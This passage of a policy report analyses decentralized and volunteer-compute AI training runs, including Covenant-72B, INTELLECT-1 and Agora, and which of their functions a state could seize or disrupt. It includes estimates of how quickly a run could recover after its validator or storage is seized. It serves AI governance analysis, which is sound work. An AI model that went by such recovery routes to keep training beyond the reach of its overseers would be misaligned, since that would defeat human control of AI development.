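# Points of leverage over decentralized and volunteer-compute AI training collectives

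## What are AI training collectives, and what would count as leverage over them?

An AI training collective is a group of separately owned computers that train one AI model together over the internet. Some of the computers belong to hobbyists who lend a gaming graphics card, some to companies or universities that a developer has invited, and some to strangers who expect payment in a crypto token. The models are small next to those of the leading laboratories, but governments still have a reason to care about them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on this kind of training staying far behind the frontier, because a state can easily track computing power only while it is concentrated in a few large buildings.

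Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, worry that a training run with no central operator would leave a state with no obvious point of accountability or intervention. They also list benefits, including wider access to AI and less concentration of power, so whether a state should stop such a run is debatable. If a state tried, its leverage would depend on how the parts of the run work.

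### How a model is trained

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, its weights, which start out random. Training adjusts them by repeating one cycle many times. The computer takes a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and uses the weights to predict each next token. It measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss). It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. It shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch.

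The operator periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. If training is interrupted, it resumes from the last checkpoint, so only the work done since then is lost. Anyone who has a complete checkpoint can also run the model or continue training it elsewhere.

Training a large model takes many chips. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, works on different text, and exchanges gradients with the others after every step so that the copies stay identical. This exchange is quick inside a data centre but far too slow over home connections. Epoch AI calculates that at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

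The remedy is to communicate less. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each peer (one participant, whether a single graphics card or a server with eight) trains alone for a number of steps and then sends only the net change in its weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, use a compressed version of the same idea. If θ stands for the shared weights at the start of a round and θᵣ for peer r's weights after its solitary steps, the peer computes

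Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

and this difference is the pseudo-gradient. The peers average the compressed differences into one Δ, and all of them move to the new shared weights θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the move. Their peers took 30 steps per round, and compression made each message more than 146 times smaller than an uncompressed one.

This reduces the model's quality somewhat. Epoch AI infers from published experiments that going from one peer to eight does as much harm to the model as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 peers would need six times the compute of a centralised run to get the same result. That is a real handicap, though a collective can make up for it by spending more or training for longer.

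Other collectives split the model itself among their participants. In Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, each peer holds only a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the peer with the next ones. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that this lets consumer graphics cards take part in training a model too big for any one of them. It also means no participant needs to hold the complete weights.

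### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers each keep a copy of, with a shared rule for agreeing on the next entry. The computers that add entries are called block producers, and they can delay or refuse a transaction. A token is a unit on this ledger, and owning one means holding the cryptographic key that can transfer it. Tokens have a price because people can trade them for ordinary money on exchanges. Many networks also create new tokens by a fixed rule and pay them to participants, which is called emission.

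Stake is a quantity of tokens that a holder locks up to gain voting or scoring power. Networks use it because one actor can easily pose as a thousand online (a Sybil attack). If each name had one vote, whoever created the most names would control the network. If power depends on stake instead, extra names give the attacker no advantage.

A training collective can use a blockchain to register its peers and pay them. Lidin and colleagues coordinated and rewarded Covenant-72B's peers through Bittensor, a blockchain divided into "subnets" that each pay for a different task. The peers' chips did the training, and the bulky pseudo-gradients travelled through commercial cloud storage. A scoring validator tested the updates and decided which ones to use. Crypto writers often call block producers "validators" too, but they do a different job and have different powers. A collective doesn't need a blockchain,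 though. Agora admits its peers through an ordinary web service.

### Three arrangements that share a name

Writers use "decentralized training" for at least three different things, and a government's position differs a good deal between them.

Decentralised training can mean a single company spreading a training run over several of its own data centres, usually because a single site with several gigawatts of power is hard to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a ten-gigawatt version that could support a training run 100 times larger than that of xAI's Grok 4. Kryś and colleagues propose calling this "distributed" training and cite GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. They reserve "decentralised" for training on computing power that a community supplies without a central coordinator.

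That distinction is the right one to draw first, but "decentralised" still covers two situations that a state would find quite different. In a permissioned run, the organiser approves every peer, so someone has drawn up a list of approved partners. Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024, as their example of decentralised training, but Lidin and colleagues class it as permissioned, with at most 14 peers and 112 graphics processors at a time. The Psyche network of Nous Research, another start-up, also began as a permissioned test, according to the company's *Democratizing AI*.

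A permissionless run admits anyone who meets its technical rules, whether volunteers or strangers working for tokens. The label deserves some suspicion, because openness is a selling point. Covenant-72B required no approval, but each peer was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, says renting such a machine costs about $50 an hour and concludes that "almost no one can join". He works for Macrocosmos, a competitor, but Covenant's own report confirms the hardware requirement. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, counts about 20 distinct peers. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a crypto company's blog post, gives more than 70. Both can be right if the larger number includes everyone who took part at some point.

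Avraham and colleagues describe Pluralis-8B, the main run on Agora, as permissionless and count 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, over 40 days. On 19 May 2026, however, Pluralis's public dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power and the contributors 8%. The split may have been different in other weeks, but on that day the run was closer to a company project with volunteers attached than to a volunteer project. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised, and neither of these two later runs gives much reason to revise that finding.

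### From Folding@home to Covenant-72B

Pooling strangers' computers is an old idea. By Kryś and colleagues' count, Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, drew on about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak. Protein simulation divides into separate jobs that volunteers' computers can finish without communicating with each other. But training requires every peer to repeatedly synchronize to the same weights, so volunteer training had to wait for techniques like DiLoCo.

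Models then grew fairly quickly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, records models with 700 million and 7 billion parameters (another word for weights) on Bittensor by August 2024, and INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion that November. Nous Research's Consilience, with 40 billion, followed. Covenant AI announced its 72-billion-parameter model in March 2026.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to the size of a training run, because a developer can start training a huge model and stop after two days. Macrocosmos did this with Orion-100B. Cruz presents it as the largest run of its kind, but it used 48 rented processors in five American data centres and ended early because of cost. A better measure is the total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP, which for ordinary models is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The table applies that rule to figures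 from Lidin and colleagues, Avraham and colleagues, Cruz, and Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, which lists the company's runs up to September 2026. The Grok 4 figure is an estimate by Epoch AI.

| Run | Year | Who supplied the computers | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | Approved partners | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (first run) | 2025 | Approved partners | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
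| Covenant-72B | 2026 | Open enrolment, for tokens | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | Pluralis and volunteers | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | Macrocosmos, on rented processors | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-13B | 2026 | Pluralis and volunteers | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| Grok 4, for comparison | 2025 | One company | not public | not public | 5 × 10²⁶ |

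Covenant-72B is thus the largest documented open run. It used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. No larger open run appears to have finished between March and early October 2026. The BlockEden.xyz post describes a plan for a trillion-parameter run on Bittensor. The training run announced at Bittensor's conference in late September had 8 billion parameters and cost $6,500, according to a press release, BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026).

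A model trained with a thousandth of the compute used at the frontier can still be usable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, Lidin and colleagues measured 67.1% for Covenant-72B and 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B scored lower than Llama 2 70B on several other tests. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, but the checkpoints are public, so others can check the results.

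It is harder to say how long the gap will last. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute of decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year at the frontier. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Judging from earlier networks, Epoch AI doubts that organisers can gather enough hardware for that, and expects no catch-up this decade. A network with the peak throughput of Folding@home, running for 100 days, would deliver about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth some $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware would allow a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin shows that a token can attract that much capital, but it is weak evidence that a training token would.

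Growth since then appears slower than the trend. Epoch AI's December study put the largest decentralised pre-training runs to that point between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Covenant-72B falls within that range. If compute were still growing twentyfold a year, the increase should be visible after ten months. Such runs are few and irregular, so one flat year proves little, but it is some evidence against assuming that the fast growth will continue. Even the Decentralization Research Center, which studies alternatives to concentrated AI, reported in October 2026 that frontier-scale training remains concentrated.

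### Punishment and denial

The theory of deterrence comes from nuclear strategy. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, distinguished two ways to deter in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment threatens costs that fall on the aggressor whether or not the attack succeeds, as nuclear retaliation would. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, as an army able to hold the contested ground would. A rough formula captures the difference. An actor goes ahead when

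pB > C + qL

where p is the chance of success, B the benefit, C the ordinary cost of trying, q the chance that punishment follows and L the loss it would bring. Punishment raises q or L. Denial lowers p.

Snyder distinguished both from defence, which limits the damage once deterrence has failed. A state that seizes a server mid-run is defending itself, and the seizure deters only if the next group of organisers expects the same treatment and decides not to start.

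Thomas Schelling, an economist, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to hurt works only with an assurance that the victim can avoid the pain by complying. He also distinguished deterrence from "compellence", which means making someone act, including stopping what they are already doing. Compellence is usually harder. A collective can comply with an order to abandon a run in progress only if someone is able to end the run, and there may be no such person.

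Tests for a target follow from this. A good target for punishment is:

- Identifiable. The state has to know whom it is threatening, and that person has to believe it.
- Within reach of the state's courts, police or banks, or those of a willing ally.
- Valued by someone who can change the conduct. Fining a peer whose departure makes no difference to the run only hurts the peer.
- Spared on compliance. If the loss comes either way, there is no reason to give in.

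Denial does not depend on anyone's feelings about the target, so its tests are more mechanical:

- Locatable. An address is enough, and the owner's name may not matter.
- Within reach, by a legal order, a technical attack or physical force.
- Needed by the run. Pluralis-8B kept going through 607 departures of nodes, so removing one more would have achieved nothing.
- Slow to replace, measured against the length of the run. In a 40-day run, a part that takes one day to replace costs a fortieth of the schedule if a recent checkpoint survives. A part that takes three weeks costs half of it. A state that can remove the replacement too does better, provided it can find it.

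A conventional data centre passes nearly all of these tests. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost some $35 billion. Satellite images and building permits show its location, the companies behind it are publicly known, and American courts have jurisdiction over them. Their managers value the site and decide what runs on it, and a court can impose a daily fine and lift it the day they comply. The authorities could also deny use of the site by cutting its power. A large training run could not do without the site, and a replacement would take years to build.

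Whether a state can reach a data centre depends on which state it is. A foreign government would need American cooperation or a missile strike, and a strike would destroy the data centre, so the government could no longer offer to spare it. The company might also move a checkpoint to another of its sites and continue training there, which makes any one building less necessary. That weakens denial more than punishment, because the same company owns both sites. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the news outlet Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even across multiple locations, so the list of owners to watch stays short.

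## Which parts of a decentralized training run are still central?

A training collective has no equivalent of the New Carlisle data centre, but its peers still depend on things that somebody has to provide for all of them. The way the peers train together determines what those things are.

### Training with little communication

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, treat the peers' solitary training as an inner loop and the averaging as an outer loop. The inner loop lasts H steps and uses AdamW, a standard rule for adjusting weights. In a simplified version of the notation used by Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, one round looks like this:

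θᵣ = θ after H steps of AdamW on Dᵣ

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

Δ = (1/R) Σ Δᵣ

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

An arrow means the right-hand side replaces the left. As before, θ is the shared weights, θᵣ is peer r's weights after the steps it takes alone, Δᵣ is its pseudo-gradient, and Δ is the average pseudo-gradient. R is the number of peers, and Dᵣ is the text peer r trains on. The momentum m is a fading record of earlier averages and starts at zero. How slowly it fades depends on β, which is between 0 and 1, and α is the outer learning rate.

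Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight workers and H = 500 on a model of 150 million parameters. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower perplexity means less prediction error. An ordinary run with the same compute, which used batches eight times larger and exchanged gradients at every step, reached 15.30. But another run with the same compute kept the small batches, took eight times as many steps and reached 14.72. So DiLoCo gives up some quality for speed and fewer messages, which fits the penalty that Epoch AI infers.

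DiLoCo makes messages rare, but it doesn't make them small. Each pseudo-gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues propose, sends only the largest entries. The inner loop and Δᵣ stay the same, and the rest of the round becomes:

aᵣ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ

cᵣ = Q(Topₖ(aᵣ))

eᵣ ← aᵣ − cᵣ

Δ = (1/R) Σ cᵣ

θ ← θ − αΔ

eᵣ is peer r's store of changes that it has not yet sent. It starts at zero, and β now sets how slowly it fades. The peer adds its new pseudo-gradient to the store to get aᵣ. Topₖ keeps the k largest entries in each block of weights and sets the rest to zero, then Q rounds the remaining values to a few bits to produce the message, cᵣ. Whatever the message leaves out goes back into eᵣ, so a small change that recurs round after round eventually becomes large enough to send. This version has no momentum m because eᵣ does much the same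 job.

SparseLoCo cut each message from 512 megabytes to 17 in a test with eight peers, 15 steps per round and a model of 512 million parameters. Its final loss was 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary training.

Neither set of equations requires a central computer, because any peer that has all R messages can compute the average itself. But if one peer averages twenty messages and another averages nineteen, their weights differ from then on, and their next pseudo-gradients start from different points. All peers must therefore use the same list of messages and the same settings, and some person or program has to choose both.

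### One round of Covenant-72B

Covenant AI began training Covenant-72B on 12 September 2025, about six months before announcing the finished model. The report by Lidin and colleagues gives enough detail to follow a single round.

Each peer starts with the shared weights and has 20 minutes to take 30 steps. Each step processes 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, which comes to about 12 million tokens per round. The peer then compresses its pseudo-gradient with SparseLoCo, which keeps 64 entries from each block of 4,096. Each kept entry takes 14 bits instead of 32, with 2 for its value and 12 for its position in the block. This makes the message 146 times smaller, roughly 2 gigabytes instead of 290.

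The peer uploads this message to its own storage bucket on Cloudflare R2, a commercial cloud service. When it joined, it posted the bucket's location and a read key on the Bittensor blockchain so the other participants could find and read it. A scoring validator collects the messages, tests some of them with a mechanism called Gauntlet, and publishes a list of at most 20 to use. Every peer downloads the listed messages directly from the buckets, averages them and updates its weights. The exchange takes about 70 seconds, so the processors spend about 94.5% of their time computing. The final checkpoint came after 6,190 rounds, or about three months of uninterrupted work at this pace.

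The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the same report's assumed download speed of at most 500 megabits a second. At that speed, twenty 2-gigabyte messages would take more than ten minutes. The peers may have had much faster links, which would be normal for machines of this class.

A mean of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the average. At the expected minimum of eight processors per peer, about 195 processors were working and about 135 contributed to each round. The surplus is deliberate, so that when one peer drops out, another that is already training takes its place. The cap of 20 probably also explains why Clark counted about 20 peers.

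Lidin and colleagues found at least 70 different peer IDs on the blockchain over the whole run. They treat this as a minimum number of participants, because an ID can change owners without changing the count. But one owner can also hold several IDs, so fewer than 70 people or firms could be behind the run.

### How Gauntlet picks the updates

An open run has to deal with strangers who send useless updates, whether through a fault or to collect tokens without doing the work. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, designed Gauntlet for this. It tries out a peer's update on a copy of the model and computes

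score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − sΔᵣ, D)

where L(θ, D) is the loss of a model with weights θ on a random sample of text D, and s is a small step size. The score is the improvement that this one update would bring by itself. A harmful update gets a negative score.

Testing every update this way would take too long, so the scoring validator tests a random few each round. In an early run with 1.2 billion parameters, it tested five per round. Because raw scores vary a good deal between rounds, the validator ranks those few updates against one another and feeds the result into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which builds up a long-term ranking of all the peers.

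A peer could still copy someone else's update and submit it as its own. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the text and measures whether the peer's update improves the model more on that portion than on other text, as it should if the peer trained on it. A copied update should show no such difference. The validator also runs checks that need less compute on many more peers, such as whether the message arrived within the permitted window and whether a few sample weights from the peer match the validator's copy of the model.

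The peers with the best combined scores count equally in the average, and the others have no effect on the model. In the 2025 design, a peer's share of the tokens is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score in the group. If the lowest score is zero, one peer with a score of 10 earns ten times as much as ten peers with a score of 1 put together. Lidin and colleagues wanted to discourage people from splitting their hardware into many weak peers. The rule also favours a small group of powerful machines, even though the project is meant to open training to everyone.

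Bittensor lets several validators score the same subnet and combines their scores to determine pay. In the Gauntlet paper's design, however, only the validator with the largest stake supplies the list of accepted updates and the location of the checkpoints that newcomers load. Lidin and colleagues call this a simplification and say that later versions could decentralise it.

Peers can modify their own software, so they could ignore the list. They follow it because a peer that averages a different set of updates drifts from the validator's copy of the model, fails the next check and loses income. One participant therefore controls the model's contents in practice, as long as it has the largest stake and the others want to be paid.

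One validator was still responsible for checkpoints during the 72-billion-parameter run. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from that run, identifies it as the validator with the largest stake, "or the most trustworthy one". The report also notes that the validator had been unstable at this scale, partly because it ran out of memory, and that such failures can put the peers out of sync with one another. This is good evidence of how much the run depended on one participant, because the team had a strong incentive to present its system as decentralised.

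### What else stayed central

Cloudflare carried all the updates. Each peer controlled its own storage bucket, but Cloudflare hosted every bucket, and the Gauntlet paper acknowledges that all communication has to pass through the provider. The team used a storage provider because firewalls often block direct connections between strangers' computers, and because the provider's timestamps show who uploaded on time. Gauntlet's software uses a storage interface that many companies support, so the team seems to have chosen a single provider for convenience.

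The training text also came from one place. Covenant AI took web text from DCLM, a public collection, converted it into about 1.09 trillion tokens in advance, and put the pieces in cloud storage for the peers to download. This saved each peer some work and kept everyone's assignments consistent. Gauntlet requires that consistency because the validator can test a peer on its assigned text only if both have the same copy.

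Peers supplied nearly all the computing power for Covenant-72B, but the organisers' choice of data for the last stretch of training accounts for a good part of its best-known result, its MMLU score. The organisers switched to a better mixture of 14.2 billion tokens, including instructions, program code and mathematics. That was only 1.3% of the training tokens, yet it raised the score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Without it, Covenant-72B would have scored below Llama 2 70B.

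The organisers also adjusted the training during the run. They had planned to reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in the inner loop, gradually over the run. About 80,000 steps in, fewer peers were taking part than they had expected, and the run needed more rounds to get through its text. They held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps, or 450 rounds, and then let it fall again. At around 110,000 steps the loss stopped improving, so they cut the outer learning rate α from 1 to 0.65. Finally, they turned the model into a chatbot by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens outside the collective.

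A run with no organisers could fix its schedule in software at the start. It could then respond to a shortage of peers, or to a loss that had stopped falling, only if someone had foreseen the problem and written a rule for it. Deciding how to handle such problems therefore seems harder to distribute than storage or data, at least if the run is meant to produce a good model.

Covenant AI also wrote and updated the software. It gave participants a standard training program and let them improve it. When peers found ways to train faster, the team shortened the time window for everyone. During the run, it revised the reward rules to deal with peers that kept submitting at the wrong moment. A peer that ignored such changes would have missed deadlines and lost its pay.

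Registration took place on Bittensor and required no approval, but places are limited. A subnet has room for 64 scoring validators and 192 working peers, according to *Bittensor und TAO* from the crypto news site CVJ.CH, and the subnet's owner sets its rules. CVJ.CH also reports that the Opentensor Foundation controls block production. Covenant AI later left the network, accusing Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising too much control. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations.

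The run needed these functions at very different intervals. It needed the scoring validator and Cloudflare every round, or about every 21 minutes. It needed the data store less urgently, because peers downloaded their text ahead of time. Registration mattered mainly to newcomers. Learning-rate decisions came only a few times in several months, and a person with a laptop could have made them from anywhere. The functions a state could locate most easily are not necessarily the hardest for a collective to replace.

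### How other designs divide the work

INTELLECT-1 needed no Gauntlet because Prime Intellect knew its peers, and the software simply averaged what they sent. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports 30 contributors over 42 days. In each round, every machine, or node, took 100 training steps, which lasted about 38 minutes. The nodes then passed partial sums around a ring, each to its neighbour, until all of them had the total. In the global configuration this typically took nearly eight minutes, far longer than Covenant-72B's exchange, although INTELLECT-1 was a much smaller model. But no storage company had to hold the pseudo-gradients.

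Newcomers downloaded the current weights from any active node while the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes, so they didn't need a central copy of the model either.

The design still had some shared parts. Every two seconds, each node sent a signal to a master key-value store, a small database that tracked which nodes were alive. The software removed any node that sent no signal for six seconds. The nodes connected through a virtual private network from Tailscale, a commercial provider, because the team's communication library could connect only machines on a private network. Prime Intellect chose the data and changed its mixture for the last fifth of training, much as Covenant AI did later.

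INTELLECT-1 was less centralised than Covenant-72B in several respects, even though it admitted only approved partners. Those partners could exchange updates directly because they trusted one another. An open run lets anyone join, but it needs a judge in every round, and Covenant AI gave that job to a single validator. Permissionless entry and decentralised operation are separate properties, and at least in these two runs, open entry came with more centralised operation.

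Prime Intellect used a blockchain to train its next model, but a central program, the orchestrator, still organised the work. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a new node registers on a ledger and appears in a discovery service. The orchestrator checks that service periodically and invites new nodes to contribute. The ledger validates the invitation, but the orchestrator creates the tasks and hands them out whenever a node reports that it is online. A node that misses too many reports loses its place on the ledger.

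Nous Research put more of the coordination for Psyche on a blockchain. Psyche's coordinator is a program on Solana, a large public blockchain. It keeps the list of participants and moves the run from one phase to the next, so no single company's server has to do that job. But the program can enforce a closed list as well as an open one. Lidin and colleagues class Consilience, which ran on Psyche, as whitelisted, so someone had to decide who could take part.

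Consilience also used a different training method, DeMo, in which peers compress their updates heavily but exchange them after every step. In Sarfi and colleagues' comparison on a small model, DeMo needed 2,445 exchanges, while SparseLoCo needed 163. DeMo relies on frequent contact between peers regardless of who runs the coordinator.

Hivemind, an open-source library for volunteer training, goes furthest in removing the central directory. Its peers find one another through a distributed hash table, a directory stored in pieces across the peers. A newcomer contacts one peer already in the network, which passes the query along until it reaches one that has the answer. Hivemind can also average updates within small groups, so the whole network never has to synchronize at once. Jaghouar and colleagues came to regard Tailscale as a bottleneck and wanted a replacement that worked over the public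 internet, as Hivemind does.

The newcomer still has to get the address of that one peer, usually from the organisers. A directory also only helps peers find each other, and offers no way to check whose work is good enough to use. Michael Diskin and colleagues used Hivemind for a volunteer run in 2021, but Lidin and colleagues count that run among the projects that relied on whitelisted contributors.

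All these designs give every peer a complete copy of the model. Pluralis instead splits the layers among its peers, and its founder, Long (2024), explains why in *Decentralized Training Looms*. One layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card. Long cites an earlier experiment that trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over internet-grade connections at about half the normal speed.

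When a model is split across peers, someone has to make sure that several peers hold copies of each part, even as peers come and go. Otherwise, if the only peer holding the twelfth layer leaves, the model loses that layer. Agora's web service for admitting peers also gives Pluralis a role when new machines join.

*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches by applying SparseLoCo to a model divided into stages, with a separate pseudo-gradient and store of unsent changes for each stage. That would lower the hardware requirement, which is the main barrier to joining a run like Covenant-72B. The peers would still have to agree on which updates to average.

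*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a protocol in which each peer trains its part of the model without waiting for results from the other parts. Either a coordinator or a group of peers can publish the current weights and average the updates. The shared test run, on one machine with eight processors, used a coordinator. Somebody must also choose the deadline for updates. In simulations, the model was as good as one trained in lockstep when 86% of updates arrived on time, but quality dropped sharply once that share fell below about 60%. These are small experiments by a company that is promoting the method, so they are weak evidence about large runs, but they suggest that whoever sets the deadline has considerable influence over the result.

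### Who runs each function

The last column of the table gives examples of other arrangements. "BlockTrain" is the protocol from Toth and Oprisa.

| Function | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-1 | Other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting peers | Open registration on Bittensor, within the subnet's limits | Prime Intellect, by approval | Agora: a web service run by Pluralis. Consilience: a list of approved peers |
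| Tracking who is present | Scoring validator | Master key-value store | Hivemind: a directory that the peers hold jointly |
| Setting the timetable | Covenant AI | Prime Intellect | Psyche: a program on Solana |
| Choosing which updates count | Scoring validator with the largest stake | No selection among approved nodes | BlockTrain: a coordinator or group of peers, by deadline |
| Carrying the updates | Cloudflare | The nodes themselves, over Tailscale's private network | Hivemind: the peers themselves, over the public internet |
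| Giving newcomers the current weights | Scoring validator with the largest stake | Any active node | Split models: peers that hold the same part |
| Preparing the training text | Covenant AI | Prime Intellect | Consilience: Nous Research |
| Changing the learning rate or data mixture | Covenant AI | Prime Intellect | Consilience: Nous Research |
| Writing and updating the software | Covenant AI | Prime Intellect | Psyche: Nous Research. Agora: Pluralis |

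## Would seizing the coordinating servers stop a run?

Losing the scoring validator, which chose the updates to average, would have stopped Covenant-72B's training sooner than losing any other central function. If a state had seized the validator's machine, each peer would have finished its 30 steps and uploaded its pseudo-gradient, but would then have had no list of updates to average. Training would have stopped within about 21 minutes, though probably not for good, because every peer held a complete copy of the model.

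### Replacing the scoring validator

Every peer had the same weights at the end of each round, so after a seizure the organisers could set up a validator on another machine, load the weights from any peer and continue from the last completed round. They would need only one unaltered copy, as long as they could recognise it. With about 24 active peers, they could compare copies to identify a peer that had altered its weights, unless most of the others had made the same change.

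One peer would need almost six hours to copy the whole model to a new validator. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion weights, which take up 291 gigabytes at four bytes each, and Lidin and colleagues assumed that a peer could upload at no more than 110 megabits a second and download at no more than 500. At those speeds, five peers sending different portions could finish in about 80 minutes.

Gauntlet's long-term ranking of the peers is more fragile. If the only copy was on the seized machine, the new validator would have to rebuild it from a few tests per round, and would be worse at spotting bad updates in the meantime.

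The organisers might also have trouble giving the new validator the old one's authority. That authority came from the old validator's stake on Bittensor, which is tied to a cryptographic key that the operator can keep off the server. If the operator has a backup of the key, a rented machine could take over under the same identity. Otherwise, the organisers would have to change the peers' software or persuade token holders to move their stake to another validator. Either could take longer than copying the weights, because people would have to agree to it.

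They would also need to agree on a starting point. In an early version of Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues let the peers' and validators' models drift apart somewhat. They found this caused significant problems because the validator could not easily separate the effect of a peer's work from that of the drift. Two groups that restarted from different rounds would have the same difficulty scoring each other's peers.

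Some practical evidence suggests that a run can survive trouble with its validator. Covenant AI's progress report described the lead validator as unstable, but the run still finished. However, the team kept its staff, accounts and code throughout, and a state that seized the server might take some of those too.

### What a day's outage costs

Suppose the organisers need a full day to get going again. The cost follows from the figures that Lidin and colleagues published:

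- Tokens per peer per round: 30 steps × 192 passages × 2,048 tokens ≈ 11.8 million
- Tokens per round: 11.8 million × 16.9 contributing peers ≈ 199 million
- Rounds in the run: 1.1 trillion ÷ 199 million ≈ 5,500
- Rounds per day: 1,440 minutes ÷ 21.2 minutes ≈ 68
- Share of the run: 68 ÷ 5,500 ≈ 1.2%

The final checkpoint is numbered 6,190, which is higher than the count of 5,500 rounds. The two counts would match if the average round had included about 15 updates instead of 16.9. The discrepancy makes little difference here, because a day's outage loses 1.1% of the run if the count is 6,190.

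The outage would also waste money if the peers kept paying for idle machines. Cruz puts the rent for a suitable machine at $50 an hour, so 24.4 peers would spend about $29,000 a day. That would be a nuisance, but it seems unlikely to deter a group that had planned to train for three months.

### Losing storage, software or engineers

An order to Cloudflare would have stopped Covenant-72B about as quickly as seizing the validator, because every update passed through Cloudflare's storage. The peers would still have had their weights. To resume, each would have had to set up a storage bucket with another provider and post the bucket's location and read key on the blockchain. The software could already work with other providers, so a prepared team could plausibly have switched within a day or two, though an unprepared one might have needed longer, especially if some peers were slow to respond.

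Losing the store of training text would have had a delayed effect. The organisers could have rebuilt most of it from the public collection they had used, but they would also have had to restore the record of which peer was assigned which text.

Seizing the team's code server would mainly have made it harder to distribute repairs, because others already had copies of the software. Every peer had the training program, and any working validator had the scoring program. Lidin and colleagues had also published Gauntlet's method after running it for 20,000 rounds on a smaller model, so another team could have rebuilt it.

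The engineers who write those repairs are harder to replace, although their absence might not matter for weeks. Covenant-72B's training could presumably have continued without them until something went wrong, as it did when the loss stopped improving late in the run. If nobody had been available to cut the outer learning rate, training could have continued on schedule but produced a worse model.

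The nearest real case is a voluntary departure. On 9 April 2026, after the model was finished, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, as reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Some of the expertise stayed behind, since Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves was a co-author of the Gauntlet paper. Other teams on the network kept training models. One of them, Chutes, used consumer graphics cards for the 8-billion-parameter run in BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release. But no open run of Covenant-72B's size appears to have finished on Bittensor in the six months after the departure. A shortage of engineers could explain that, but so could a lack of money or interest, so the case is only suggestive.

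Seizing INTELLECT-1's master key-value store would probably have broken up the group, but the nodes would have kept their weights and could have regrouped around a new store. Psyche's coordinator runs on a blockchain, so a state would have to interfere with the chain instead of seizing a server.

Contributors to *INTELLECT-2* would have found it harder to carry on by themselves. Prime Intellect trained that model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Contributors' machines generated the attempts, while separate training workers updated the weights and sent them back. If a state had seized all the training workers, the contributors would still have had recent weights, but the model would not have improved further until someone else with the necessary hardware took over the updates.

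### When no peer holds the whole model

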